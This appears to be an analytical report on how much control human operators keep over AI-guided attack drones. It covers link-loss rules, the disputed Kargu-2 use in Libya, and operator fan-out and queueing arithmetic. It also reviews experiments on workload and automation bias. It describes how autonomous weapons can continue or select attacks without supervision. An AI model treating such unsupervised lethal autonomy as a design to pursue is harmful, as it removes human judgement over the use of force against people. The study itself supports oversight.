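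Official figures from 2026 are consistent with this. In September, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. The increase doesn't show that the hit rate improved, because fitting the software to ten times as many drones would have the same effect.

The trial in the same announcement is better evidence. Seven companies each had to fly a drone 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it, and six of them passed. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* adds that the pilots had to take their hands off the controls and that passing required two hits in three attempts.

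A drone that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass such a test about 84 per cent of the time, so six passes out of seven is the expected result if CSIS's figure is right. If all seven drones hit only half the time, six or more would pass about one time in sixteen. The result is therefore decent evidence that the software hits moving vehicles more often than not on a test range. It is weaker evidence about combat, where the vehicle may be under trees and the crew is trying to evade the drone.

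A soldier named Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles driving over uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive and former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told the same outlet that fibre-optic cable had worked far better. The September 2026 trial suggests that the software has since become better at handling moving targets. But Vivdych found that cable-guided models had become the majority of the National Guard's drones by that same month, which supports Goncharuk's point.

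Cable and terminal guidance software both defeat jamming, but the choice between them matters for human control because the cable keeps the operator connected to the drone, while the software makes that connection unnecessary.

### Locking on to the wrong thing

A lock can go wrong because the operator marks the wrong object. If the operator mistakes a civilian van for an ammunition truck, the software follows the van just as closely as it would the truck. The mistake does not cause it to break off, because it is still following the object the operator marked.

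A strike can also go wrong when the operator marks the right object but the software loses it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The same error in a village street could send the drone into a house.

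In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains how the software can pick the wrong target. It compares the camera picture with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match, but it doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Smoke, dust or a similar vehicle passing in front could therefore match the examples better than the real target does.

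An operator with a working link might notice either mistake, but nobody can correct it once the link is lost. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (2026) reports that Ukrainian systems can lock on to people as well as vehicles and carry on under heavy jamming. People are the harder case because a soldier can drop his weapon and raise his hands in the last few seconds, which makes him an unlawful target but changes his outline little.

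### What happens when the link fails

Every drone with a radio link needs a rule for what to do if it loses the link. The rule matters most between target approval and impact, when the operator could still call off the strike.

| Rule when contact fails | What happens to the attack | What is left of the operator's control |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It stops, and the drone flies home if it can navigate and has enough battery | Another attack needs a working link and a new decision |
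| Wait | It stops while the drone hovers or circles | The operator can resume or cancel if contact comes back before the battery runs out |
| Self-destruct | It stops, and the drone explodes away from the target | The target is spared, but the operator may not control what lies under the explosion |
| Continue a locked attack | It goes ahead | The earlier approval stands and the operator cannot withdraw it |
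| Search and attack alone | The drone picks a target that matches its programming | The operator chose an area or a type of target, but not this one |

The rule chosen before take-off determines whether jamming can leave an attack unsupervised. Under the rules in the first three rows, losing contact has the same effect as an order to abort, so an enemy who jams the link can save the target but cannot make the drone attack without supervision. If the drone continues a locked attack, losing contact has the same effect as the operator approving the attack again. The operator was in the loop when approving the attack but is now out of it, because an abort command from the ground control station cannot reach the drone.

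Armies have good reason to want a jammed drone to continue its attack, because one that aborts is nearly useless against an enemy who jams everything, and each failure wastes a drone and exposes a crew for nothing. Once the drone has locked onto a tank in an open field, a few seconds without supervision add little risk. The case for continuing weakens as the unsupervised period gets longer and more civilians are nearby. ZIR can lock on from 1 km and operate by itself for up to 3 km, according to CSIS. At Kargu's top attack speed, 3 km would take 72 seconds, long enough for a bus to drive up to the target.

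VGI-9 has a cruise control for use before lock-on. If jamming disrupts the signal, the pilot can switch it on to hold height, speed and direction until the drone has flown through the jamming. The drone does not attack anything by itself on the way. The pilot has to regain contact, find a target and approve it before the drone attacks.

Letting a drone search for its own target is a much bigger step than letting it finish an attack on a target already locked, though people often describe both as "continuing the mission". Bondar reports that ZIR's autopilot software already allows operators to upload missions in which the drone finds and attacks targets within a set zone without communication. An expert quoted by UNN described an operator guiding a weapon to the right area, where it would search for and identify the target on its own. He also warned that an error during a 200 km autonomous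 flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

STM has changed the abort functions it advertises for Kargu. Its text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* from 2018 listed an in-flight abort and "emergency self-destruction". The company's 2021 brochure lists "mission abort and return home" instead, but keeps self-destruction for Alpagu, its fixed-wing loitering munition. Returning makes sense for a drone that can land vertically, while one launched from a catapult or tube has fewer good options. STM's brochures list these functions but do not give the rule for a Kargu that loses contact during an attack, which one would need to know to judge the company's most famous case.

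### Kargu-2 in Libya

In early 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had been trying to take Tripoli. The government announced an offensive on 27 March. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, described what followed in a report of more than 500 pages, one paragraph of which made headlines around the world.

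The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The paragraph doesn't establish that a drone had hunted people down without human control for the first time, although many news outlets took it to mean that. The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone attacked the convoys. It also gives no date or place for a Kargu-2 strike, and it does not state that any particular attack happened without an operator's approval.

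Even the sentence about data connectivity is ambiguous, because a drone with terminal guidance also needs no connection once a person has marked the target. The word "find" goes further, since it implies that the weapon looks for its own target after launch. The panel says the weapons were programmed to do this, which is evidence of more than a theoretical capability, but it does not explain in the passage how it knew. For the section as a whole, it cites confidential military sources, UN reporting, published research and social media.

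Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel also did not say Kargu-2 killed anyone. Bode and Watts think the report implies deaths, partly because the next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but in context the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Crews may well have died in them, but the panel credits the defeat of these systems to armed drones and autonomous weapons together.

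STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". He said the company used autonomy mostly for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. A spokesperson later dismissed the UN's information as "speculative, unverified". STM has a reputation and export sales to protect, but its denial does include a specific claim about the design.

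STM's own marketing had suggested something else. In its 2018 text, the company said one person could operate Kargu "in both autonomous and manual modes" and promised an "autonomous and precise hit". In a video from that year, it advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget" after the operator entered target coordinates. A person who chooses the coordinates is still choosing the target, so this falls short of "find". But the video also appeared to show the drone recognising a parked pick-up truck and then striking it. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* still referred to autonomous and manual modes in November 2020.

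After the UN report, STM changed how it described Kargu. In its 2021 brochure, it said the operator fully performed the strike "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". A press release in July of that year described Kargu's autonomy as limited to navigation. The 2021 brochure nevertheless listed "Automatic Target Selection" among the functions of the radio seeker that works with Kargu, alongside target selection with the user's help. The 2026 brochure omits the general statement that the operator performs the strike. "Man-in-the-loop" appears only in the sentence about the radio seeker, which detects transmitters autonomously and attacks them under human control.

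Bode and Watts conclude that STM most likely changed its description of the weapon and not the weapon itself, and the timing supports them. But the earlier description may have been exaggerated, since "autonomous" was a selling point in 2018 and became an embarrassment in 2021. Either way, at least one set of brochures was misleading about who chooses the target. Kargu-2 was most likely present in Libya with some ability to attack without a link. Whether anyone used it there to attack a target that no person had chosen is unknown.

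### What other manufacturers say about the operator

Bode and Watts' catalogue of 24 weapons, which includes Kargu, gives some idea of whether STM is unusual. Bode and Watts compiled it from public material, starting where possible with manufacturers and defence ministries, then the press, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian sources. For each weapon they recorded how it navigates, how it finds and attacks targets, and what the operator is supposed to do. They also studied the use of loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

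Bode and Watts chose the 24 weapons to cover established producers, newer producers and weapons that had seen combat, rather than at random. They also included a few that never entered service. The weapons come from companies in ten countries, with eight of them from Israel and four from the United States. Iranian weapons such as the Shahed-136 were left out, partly because there was too little information about their autonomy. Percentages calculated from the catalogue therefore describe only these 24 weapons.

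All 24 systems appeared to have some automated navigation, so the operator no longer did most of the work of flying the route on any of them. At least eight were also claimed to have software that recognises targets or objects. Eighteen were marketed as suitable for towns and cities, where an operator is most likely to need to abort a strike.

The clearest exception to the usual human in the loop was Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radar signals and dives at their source. It has no camera for an operator to inspect the target. If the radar switches off, it breaks off the attack and goes back to circling. Software therefore makes even the decision to abort, based on the loss of the signal rather than on a person noticing, for example, a school next to the radar.

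The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to what the operator does. Poland's WB Group advertised a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but the mode was for attacking targets that had already been selected, so it appears to be terminal guidance. Other weapons may be able to find and strike a target alone, although the manufacturer or the army requires a person to approve the strike. Bode and Watts call this a latent capability. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

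If that is right, then for some weapons the operator's role depends on a setting or an order that outsiders cannot see. Bode and Watts accept this limit. Brochures can show what a manufacturer wants buyers to believe, but not the rules under which soldiers use the weapon. Bode and Watts therefore have good evidence of how the industry describes human control, but fairly little of how much control operators have in combat.

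However, they are persuasive about the conditions in which operators work. A soldier who carries a loitering munition in a rucksack is usually close to the fighting, frightened and short of time, whereas advertisements tend to show an operator calmly inspecting a target in tidy surroundings. The soldier may accept the software's suggestion without really checking it, and the brochure would still be correct that a human had approved the strike.

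## How many drones one person can supervise: the arithmetic

Even an operator with one drone may have too little time to check a target. With several drones, the time for each check also depends on how many of the others need attention and how often. Robotics researchers worked out the basic arithmetic in the early 2000s, mainly for ground robots. It applies fairly well to drones, although it measures only the operator's time and not the quality of the decisions.

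### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it again. Suppose NT is 90 seconds and IT is 15 seconds. After attending to one drone, the operator has 90 seconds free, enough to deal with six others at 15 seconds each. By then the original drone needs attention again, so the operator can run seven drones in all. This number is the fan-out:

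fan-out = NT/IT + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out as a measure of how far a robot stretches its user's attention. Their formula was (IT + NT)/IT, where IT is interaction time and NT is neglect time. They preferred "interaction effort" to interaction time because most of the work happens in the user's head, where it is hard to time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, wrote the equivalent formula NT/IT + 1. The ratio is the number of extra robots the operator can attend to during the neglect time, and the one is the robot the operator started with.

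The operator can handle at most seven drones, because seven interactions of 15 seconds fill the whole 105-second cycle. Utilisation is then 100 per cent, which leaves no time to rest, think or deal with anything unexpected. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly when utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. Under that limit the operator could run four drones, since a fifth would raise utilisation to 71 per cent.

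Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it kept making progress. This consistently overestimated neglect time, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter trips when they did not trust it to get round an obstacle. Olsen and Wood then switched to timing how long each robot was active between commands.

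*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by splitting neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the human thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. A manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can fly unattended is therefore a poor guide to how long a nervous operator will leave it alone. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the place where it needs help. This doesn't help when a drone has to reach a target quickly.

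### Waiting time

In the basic formula, the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption by adding waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 90/30 + 1, and the fan-out falls from seven to four.

A drone can wait for three reasons:

- **The interaction itself.** The drone waits while the operator works out what is wrong and gives a command. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of IT, so WT in the formula covers only the other two.
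- **The queue.** The operator is busy with another drone.
- **Not noticing.** The operator doesn't realise that the drone needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness, and it can last from seconds to minutes.

They measured all three waits with twelve people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The wait caused by not noticing that a drone needed attention was by far the longest, averaging 264 seconds, against 82 for the interaction and 35 for the queue. Typically, someone forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the software helped. The drop was still 36 per cent when the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

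Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The ranking of the causes is therefore more useful than the number of seconds.

The formula also treats two kinds of waiting as equal. When a drone waits because the operator hasn't noticed it, nobody is helping any drone and the time is lost. When it waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work under IT. Adding queueing time therefore counts some of the operator's time twice. This makes the result rather pessimistic, although Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit, not a prediction. A bigger problem is that WT depends on the size of the fleet, because queues lengthen as drones are added. A waiting time measured with four drones is therefore a poor guide to the waiting time with ten.

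### Target approval as a queue

Queueing theory can show how the wait grows. Suppose each drone raises a request for target approval every 5 minutes on average, and a proper check takes 30 seconds on average. Both numbers are illustrative. Each drone then takes up 10 per cent of the operator's time, so utilisation is 70 per cent at seven drones and 100 per cent at ten. In the simplest standard queue, the mean wait before a check begins is:

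mean wait = checking time × utilisation/(1 − utilisation)

With seven drones, this gives a wait of 30 × 0.7/0.3, or 70 seconds. With nine, it gives 30 × 0.9/0.1, or 270 seconds. The two extra drones almost quadruple the wait because an operator with little spare time takes very long to clear a backlog. With ten, the operator has no spare time, and the queue keeps growing as long as requests keep coming.

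These results depend on the assumptions that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that checking times also vary at random, with many short checks and a few very long ones. They also depend on one operator handling requests one at a time, in order, without tiring or giving up, and on each drone raising new requests at the same rate even while an earlier one is waiting. Engineers make the same assumptions about computers, as in *A UAV-Aided Digital Twin Framework for IoT Networks* (2025), where many sensors share one processor on a drone.

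Changing either of two assumptions makes a large difference:

| Drones | Mean wait, simple queue | If every check takes exactly 30 s | If a drone raises no new request until it has an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| 5 | 30 s | 15 s | 14 s |
| 7 | 70 s | 35 s | 25 s |
| 9 | 270 s | 135 s | 41 s |
| 10 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | 52 s |

The last column applies to drones that circle whatever they find until the operator replies. Each drone's next request comes an average of 5 minutes after the reply. The queue can't grow without limit because at most ten drones can be in it. But drones don't search while they circle, so the ten would send about a fifth fewer requests than if they never had to wait. The simple queue fits better if the drones keep searching and report whatever else they find.

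Even in a 70-second wait, a vehicle travelling at 54 km/h covers just over 1 km, and in 270 seconds it covers about 4 km. The drone therefore has to keep following it, and the surroundings may have changed completely by the end of the wait. A 270-second wait also uses up about a third of the time a Kargu can spend over an area 10 km away if it has to return.

An operator under pressure can easily shorten the queue by checking less carefully. With nine drones, cutting the average check from 30 to 20 seconds lowers utilisation from 90 to 60 per cent and the mean wait from 270 to 30 seconds. Anyone who judges the system by its response time will see a large improvement, even though the checks are less careful.

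### When the requests arrive together

The main argument that one person can handle a large fleet is often that each machine needs little of the operator's time on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5 per cent of one operator's time in one task, where a single robot needed 21 seconds of human help in 2,472 seconds of operation. For the most demanding of the four tasks, the estimate for ten robots is 31 per cent. The paper adds that these averages do not limit how many robots might call for help at the same time or how long they would wait.

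A stuck robot arm can usually wait, but a drone over a target often can't wait for long. Suppose ten drones each raise one request in an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to check properly. The checks take 5 minutes in total, so the operator's utilisation is about 8 per cent. If all ten requests arrive within the same minute, however, the operator has only 6 seconds for each to answer them all in that minute. An operator who still takes 30 seconds over each will have finished two checks by the end of the minute and will finish the tenth 5 minutes after the first request arrived.

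Such bunching is likely in an attack, because commanders may want drones to arrive together so that air defences can't deal with them one by one, and several drones may see the same convoy at once. The hourly average, though accurate, is least informative about the minute in which the operator decides whether to use force.

Spreading the attacks out would help. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested moving one of the attack times. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and their queues grew longer. Staggering an attack also gives the people being attacked more warning, so a commander may refuse.

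When an operator is too overloaded to check every request, targets escape if each attack needs approval (human in the loop), but attacks go ahead unexamined if the operator can only veto them (human on the loop). *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007) gives the example of American Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq, who had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decisions. The missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor training contributed, but even without those problems the crews would not have had time for a 30-second check.

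### What the formulas leave out

The calculations so far ignore fatigue and assume the operator works as fast in the eighth hour as in the first. Some queueing models let the operator's recent workload affect performance. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes one by Savla and Frazzoli, in which the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has been. For tasks of equal size, the best policy in their model is to assign a new task only when the operator is idle and utilisation is below a threshold. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) adds rest periods after tasks for the same purpose. In *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016), an operator with several drones becomes more likely to ignore a request when many have arrived recently. Holding requests back is sensible for surveillance,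 but in an attack a drone would have to keep its target in view while the operator rests.

The basic formulas also weight every drone and request equally. Crandall and colleagues do give a test for mixed fleets, in which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. By that test, a pilot flying one FPV drone by hand can't supervise any others, because that drone has no neglect time.

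The test does not cover a drone whose need for attention changes during the flight. To be able to call off a Kargu attack, an operator has to watch all 12 seconds of its final run. Six other drones with a neglect time of 90 seconds can easily go unattended for that long, but a second drone diving at the same moment can't, so fan-out during the final approach is effectively one. The formulas also don't distinguish a request to strike a tank in an empty field from one to strike a van in a village, although the van request needs far more checking than average.

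Dependence between drones further complicates the arithmetic. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. A group of attack drones normally meets neither condition. If one drone misses, another can take over its target, which may save work. But smoke from one strike can hide the next target from the other drones, and one jammer can interrupt several links, so that many drones need help at the same time.

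Switching between drones also takes time. The operator has to decide which drone comes next, recall what it was doing and work out what has changed. If this adds 5 seconds to each 15-second interaction in the original example, fan-out falls from seven to five and a half, so the operator can supervise only five drones. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robot. Software can pick the next drone, but this may make the switch harder because the operator doesn't know why the software chose it.

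### What automated flight changes

The usual answer to this is more automation, which works well for flying. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe the control of a drone as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next takes it along a route and away from threats, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the mission, so one person can control several drones only if software takes over the two inner loops. The outer loop requires judgement and experience, which they thought automation generally could not supply. Target recognition has improved a great deal since 2007, but it has not replaced that judgement.

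If a better autopilot raises neglect time from 90 seconds to 10 minutes, with interaction time still at 15 seconds, fan-out rises from 7 to 41. But if each of the 41 drones raises a request every 5 minutes, the operator has more than 20 minutes of checking to do in every 5 minutes. Target approval still limits one operator to fewer than ten drones. Porat and colleagues found a similar gap with experienced operators, who could monitor the health of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and cameras of only three.

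Some evidence suggests that watching a fleet gets easier per drone as the fleet grows. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, model the workload of delivery-drone pilots with a logarithmic function, because people scan a display of many aircraft efficiently. This is plausible for aircraft flying normally, but it doesn't apply to target approval, where the tenth target takes as long to check as the first.

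Automation can let one operator handle approvals for more drones if it filters out false alarms, because each drone then sends fewer requests. Better pictures and maps can also make a proper check quicker. But the operator never sees what the filter removes, and a drone with better sensors may find more targets and so send more requests.

### Sharing a pool of drones

Adding operators is the other way to shorten the queue. In m:N control, several operators (m) share a larger number of drones (N), and a drone may pass from one operator to another during a flight. Two operators sharing 14 drones have the same 1:7 ratio as two who each supervise their own seven, but in the shared pool whoever is free takes the next request, much as in a call centre.

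With the same random arrivals and 30-second checks, sharing cuts the mean wait from 70 seconds to 29, because one operator no longer sits idle while the other has a backlog. With three operators and 21 drones, the mean wait falls to 16 seconds.

This gain is easily lost, however. The free operator may never have seen the drone that needs checking, and so has to learn where it is and what it has been following. If this adds 5 seconds to every check, the mean wait with two operators and 14 drones rises back to 70 seconds.

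Much of the work on m:N control concerns civilian aircraft. For *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher to talk through 25 scenarios involving large cargo drones. When one aircraft had a problem, the pilots generally preferred to keep it and hand over the healthy ones, since a colleague would need longer to understand the problem aircraft. They made an exception when a healthy aircraft was in busy airspace and the problem aircraft was not. NASA's Langley Research Center plans to do the opposite and hand the "unhealthy" aircraft to someone who can concentrate on it, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025).

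The pilots' preference looks better for a drone with a target in view, because an operator who takes over hasn't seen what the previous one saw. Less is lost when someone else takes over the other drones. But handovers need working links and a way to confirm that the new operator has the right to take control. At the same meeting, Chris Lyman of the US Army said the military's difficulties included jamming, patchy status reports and soldiers who have other jobs to do.

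Spare capacity may be more useful than a high fan-out. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search for simulated bombs and mines with a fleet of robots, either alone or in pairs. People in pairs each controlled more than 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone, and in the harder task they answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander. They may also have found fewer bombs each. In the easier task, each member of a pair found 3.6 on average, against 5 for a person working alone, but the experiment was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Whetten and colleagues attribute it to the task, which had only five buildings to search, so a second person had little to add.

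Sharing helps least when the whole pool attacks at once, because no operator is free to help another. Two operators who receive ten requests in a minute have 12 seconds for each. Giving every target a 30-second check within that minute would take five operators, a ratio of 1:2.

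## What experiments with operators have found

The experiment most similar to directing several attack drones used simulated cruise missiles. The U.S. Navy's Tactical Tomahawk can take a new target in flight, so a controller may have to decide which missile goes where as the fighting changes. Cummings simulated that job on two screens, one of them a map of every missile and target. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 Navy personnel control 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Porat and colleagues cite the study as evidence that one person can supervise up to 12 vehicles.

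The missiles flew themselves, and the controllers matched them to targets that somebody else had already picked. The controllers did not have to identify vehicles on camera. The limit of twelve missiles therefore applies to reassigning weapons, and the limit for approving targets could be much lower.

Other work also competed for the controllers' attention. Cummings found that some participants became so absorbed in a chat window that they neglected the missiles. Ukrainian pilots who receive target messages through an app face a similar distraction, though most fly only one drone.

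### One operator, several drones

Cummings and Mitchell found earlier simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 drones, depending largely on how much of the flying the software did.

In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) showed that flying a drone interferes with searching for targets. Thirty-six licensed pilots flew simulated military missions with one drone and with two. They had to complete the route, search for targets and watch for system failures. Automatic failure alerts helped them monitor the systems and complete the route, but only an autopilot also helped them search for targets.

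Porat and colleagues started with an easier job, watching engine readings and other signs of a drone's health. Five experienced military operators first compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, and monitoring five exhausted the operators within an hour. When the screen marked each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty, the check took 2 minutes and operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds. They could then supervise about 15 drones, and felt they were losing control at the 17th.

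The researchers then added graphs of each reading over time, which cut the time needed to find the cause of a fault from an average of 13 minutes to under 5 in nearly all cases. With the graphs, operators investigated more faults but could supervise only ten drones, fewer than before. A high operator ratio can therefore mean that the operator is investigating few faults.

Operators could handle far fewer drones when they also had to control the cameras. In one experiment, ten operators tried to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Seven of them gave up before the end, even though each scenario lasted only four minutes and no two events happened at the same time.

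Operators following a vehicle through a simulated city had it in view and locked on for 42 per cent of the time with two drones, against 31 per cent with one. Without being told to, many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up, which is a good arrangement for checking a target. A ratio of 1:2 can therefore improve an operator's judgement if both drones are filming the same target.

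In the team experiments, operators had to report every vehicle coming to or going from a building and follow any with certain known features. Some of the single operators had a toolkit that could, for example, make one drone's camera follow another's, or send a camera round a list of points.

| Who ran the drones | Missed vehicles leaving | Missed suspicious vehicles | Reported the same vehicle more than once | Time for the mission to settle |
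|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, two drones | 2% | 0.5% | 15% | 10 min |
| One person, two drones | 2% | 0.7% | 5% | 6 min |
| One person with toolkit, two drones | 3% | 0.5% | 5% | 2 min |
| Three people, three drones | 1% | 0% | 25% | 13 min |
| One person with toolkit, three drones | 3% | 0.5% | 8% | 3.5 min |

With two drones, one person did about as well as two people and settled in faster. With three, the team missed fewer vehicles than the single operator, even though only the single operator had the toolkit. But the team members were watching the same place, so they kept reporting the same vehicles and took 13 minutes to organise themselves. That overlap is why a single operator sometimes does better. With four drones, some single operators ignored the fourth picture, while the team of four talked constantly.

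Each team comparison had five to eight operators, so a difference of half a percentage point means little. The suspicious vehicles also had features that the operators knew in advance. The table covers the suspicious vehicles that operators missed, but not the innocent ones they followed by mistake, and mistakenly following innocent vehicles would matter more in an attack.

### One hundred robots at Fort Campbell

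OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a programme of the U.S. military research agency DARPA that tested large groups of small robots in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied two commanders at the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell, a U.S. Army base, in November 2021.

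The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town, loaded a plan written beforehand and released it in phases. Extra orders, such as surveying a building, usually went to a group of vehicles. Software could choose the vehicles, plan their routes and replace drones whose batteries were running low. One person could run so many vehicles because they were mostly controlled in groups.

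The vehicles were inexpensive drones and ground robots. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander handled in the same way. When distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in 35 minutes. The count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. The largest shift had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, of which 110 went out, but two commanders shared them. The "100" in the title is therefore a fair description of what one person commanded if simulated vehicles are included.

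At the same exercise, a second OFFSET team set out to show that a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

Adams and colleagues measured workload in twelve shifts lasting 1 to 3.5 hours. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

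The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual part of the workload score from a model of one person supervising one drone. This is a serious weakness, because watching more vehicles would not have raised that part. The noise meter also kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. The percentage varied widely between shifts, but this variation had surprisingly little to do with the number of vehicles.

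| Shift, November 2021 | Planned vehicles | Commander measured | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 simulated | First | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 14th, 08:00 | About 90 real, plus simulated | First | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | Second | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Changing mix of real and simulated | Second | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real and 50 simulated, shared by both commanders | First | 0% |

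The first commander was overloaded most often with only 26 simulated vehicles, and hardly ever with about 90 real ones. Yet the commander's own workload ratings for the shift with 26 were the lowest of all twelve shifts. Either something other than the number of vehicles made that shift hard, or the overload score reflected something other than workload. Stress did affect the score, and Adams and colleagues think it inflated the scores on the day of the visit, when overload reached 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes.

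The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds on the 17th, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. One commander also described feeling overloaded when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles, for instance when launching a real drone instead of a simulated one could have endangered the safety crew. On another occasion, position reports were at least half a minute late. Jamming would create similar problems in a war, so the calm shifts are a poor guide to how many vehicles one person could command under attack.

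Both commanders had also worked on the system since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and ran the software that passed on orders, and a colleague often told the commanders which orders to give. The trial shows what an expert with good support can do, and an ordinary soldier would probably manage fewer vehicles.

Printed square codes on walls and boxes stood for fighters, civilians, explosives and clues. A drone's camera read each code and the software looked up its meaning, so recognising a "civilian" was as easy as scanning a barcode, and nobody had to judge whether a real person was a target. The robots then dealt with hostile codes by coming close enough to exchange a Bluetooth signal.

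The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. A commander would therefore have had trouble checking a target by eye. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase the workload, and that less reliable recognition might too.

### Approving what the software suggests

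Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. Several experiments have compared systems that need the operator's explicit consent to act (human in the loop) with systems that act unless the operator objects in time (human on the loop).

Ruff and colleagues (2002), whose work Porat and colleagues summarise, compared explicit consent and approval by silence with manual control. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The software's advice was always right for half of them and wrong 5 per cent of the time for the other half, but nobody knew which they had. People performed clearly better with explicit consent than with either of the other two methods.

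In the air-defence simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, approval by silence did best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone killed friendly forces by mistake. The groups were so small that a single careless participant could account for much of the difference. The pattern is still plausible, because software that fires without waiting will hit more targets on time, including some that a person would have rejected.

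Another drawback of approval by silence is that a commander reading the log afterwards can't tell whether anyone checked the target. An operator does nothing in either case, whether they have checked the target and agree or are looking at another drone.

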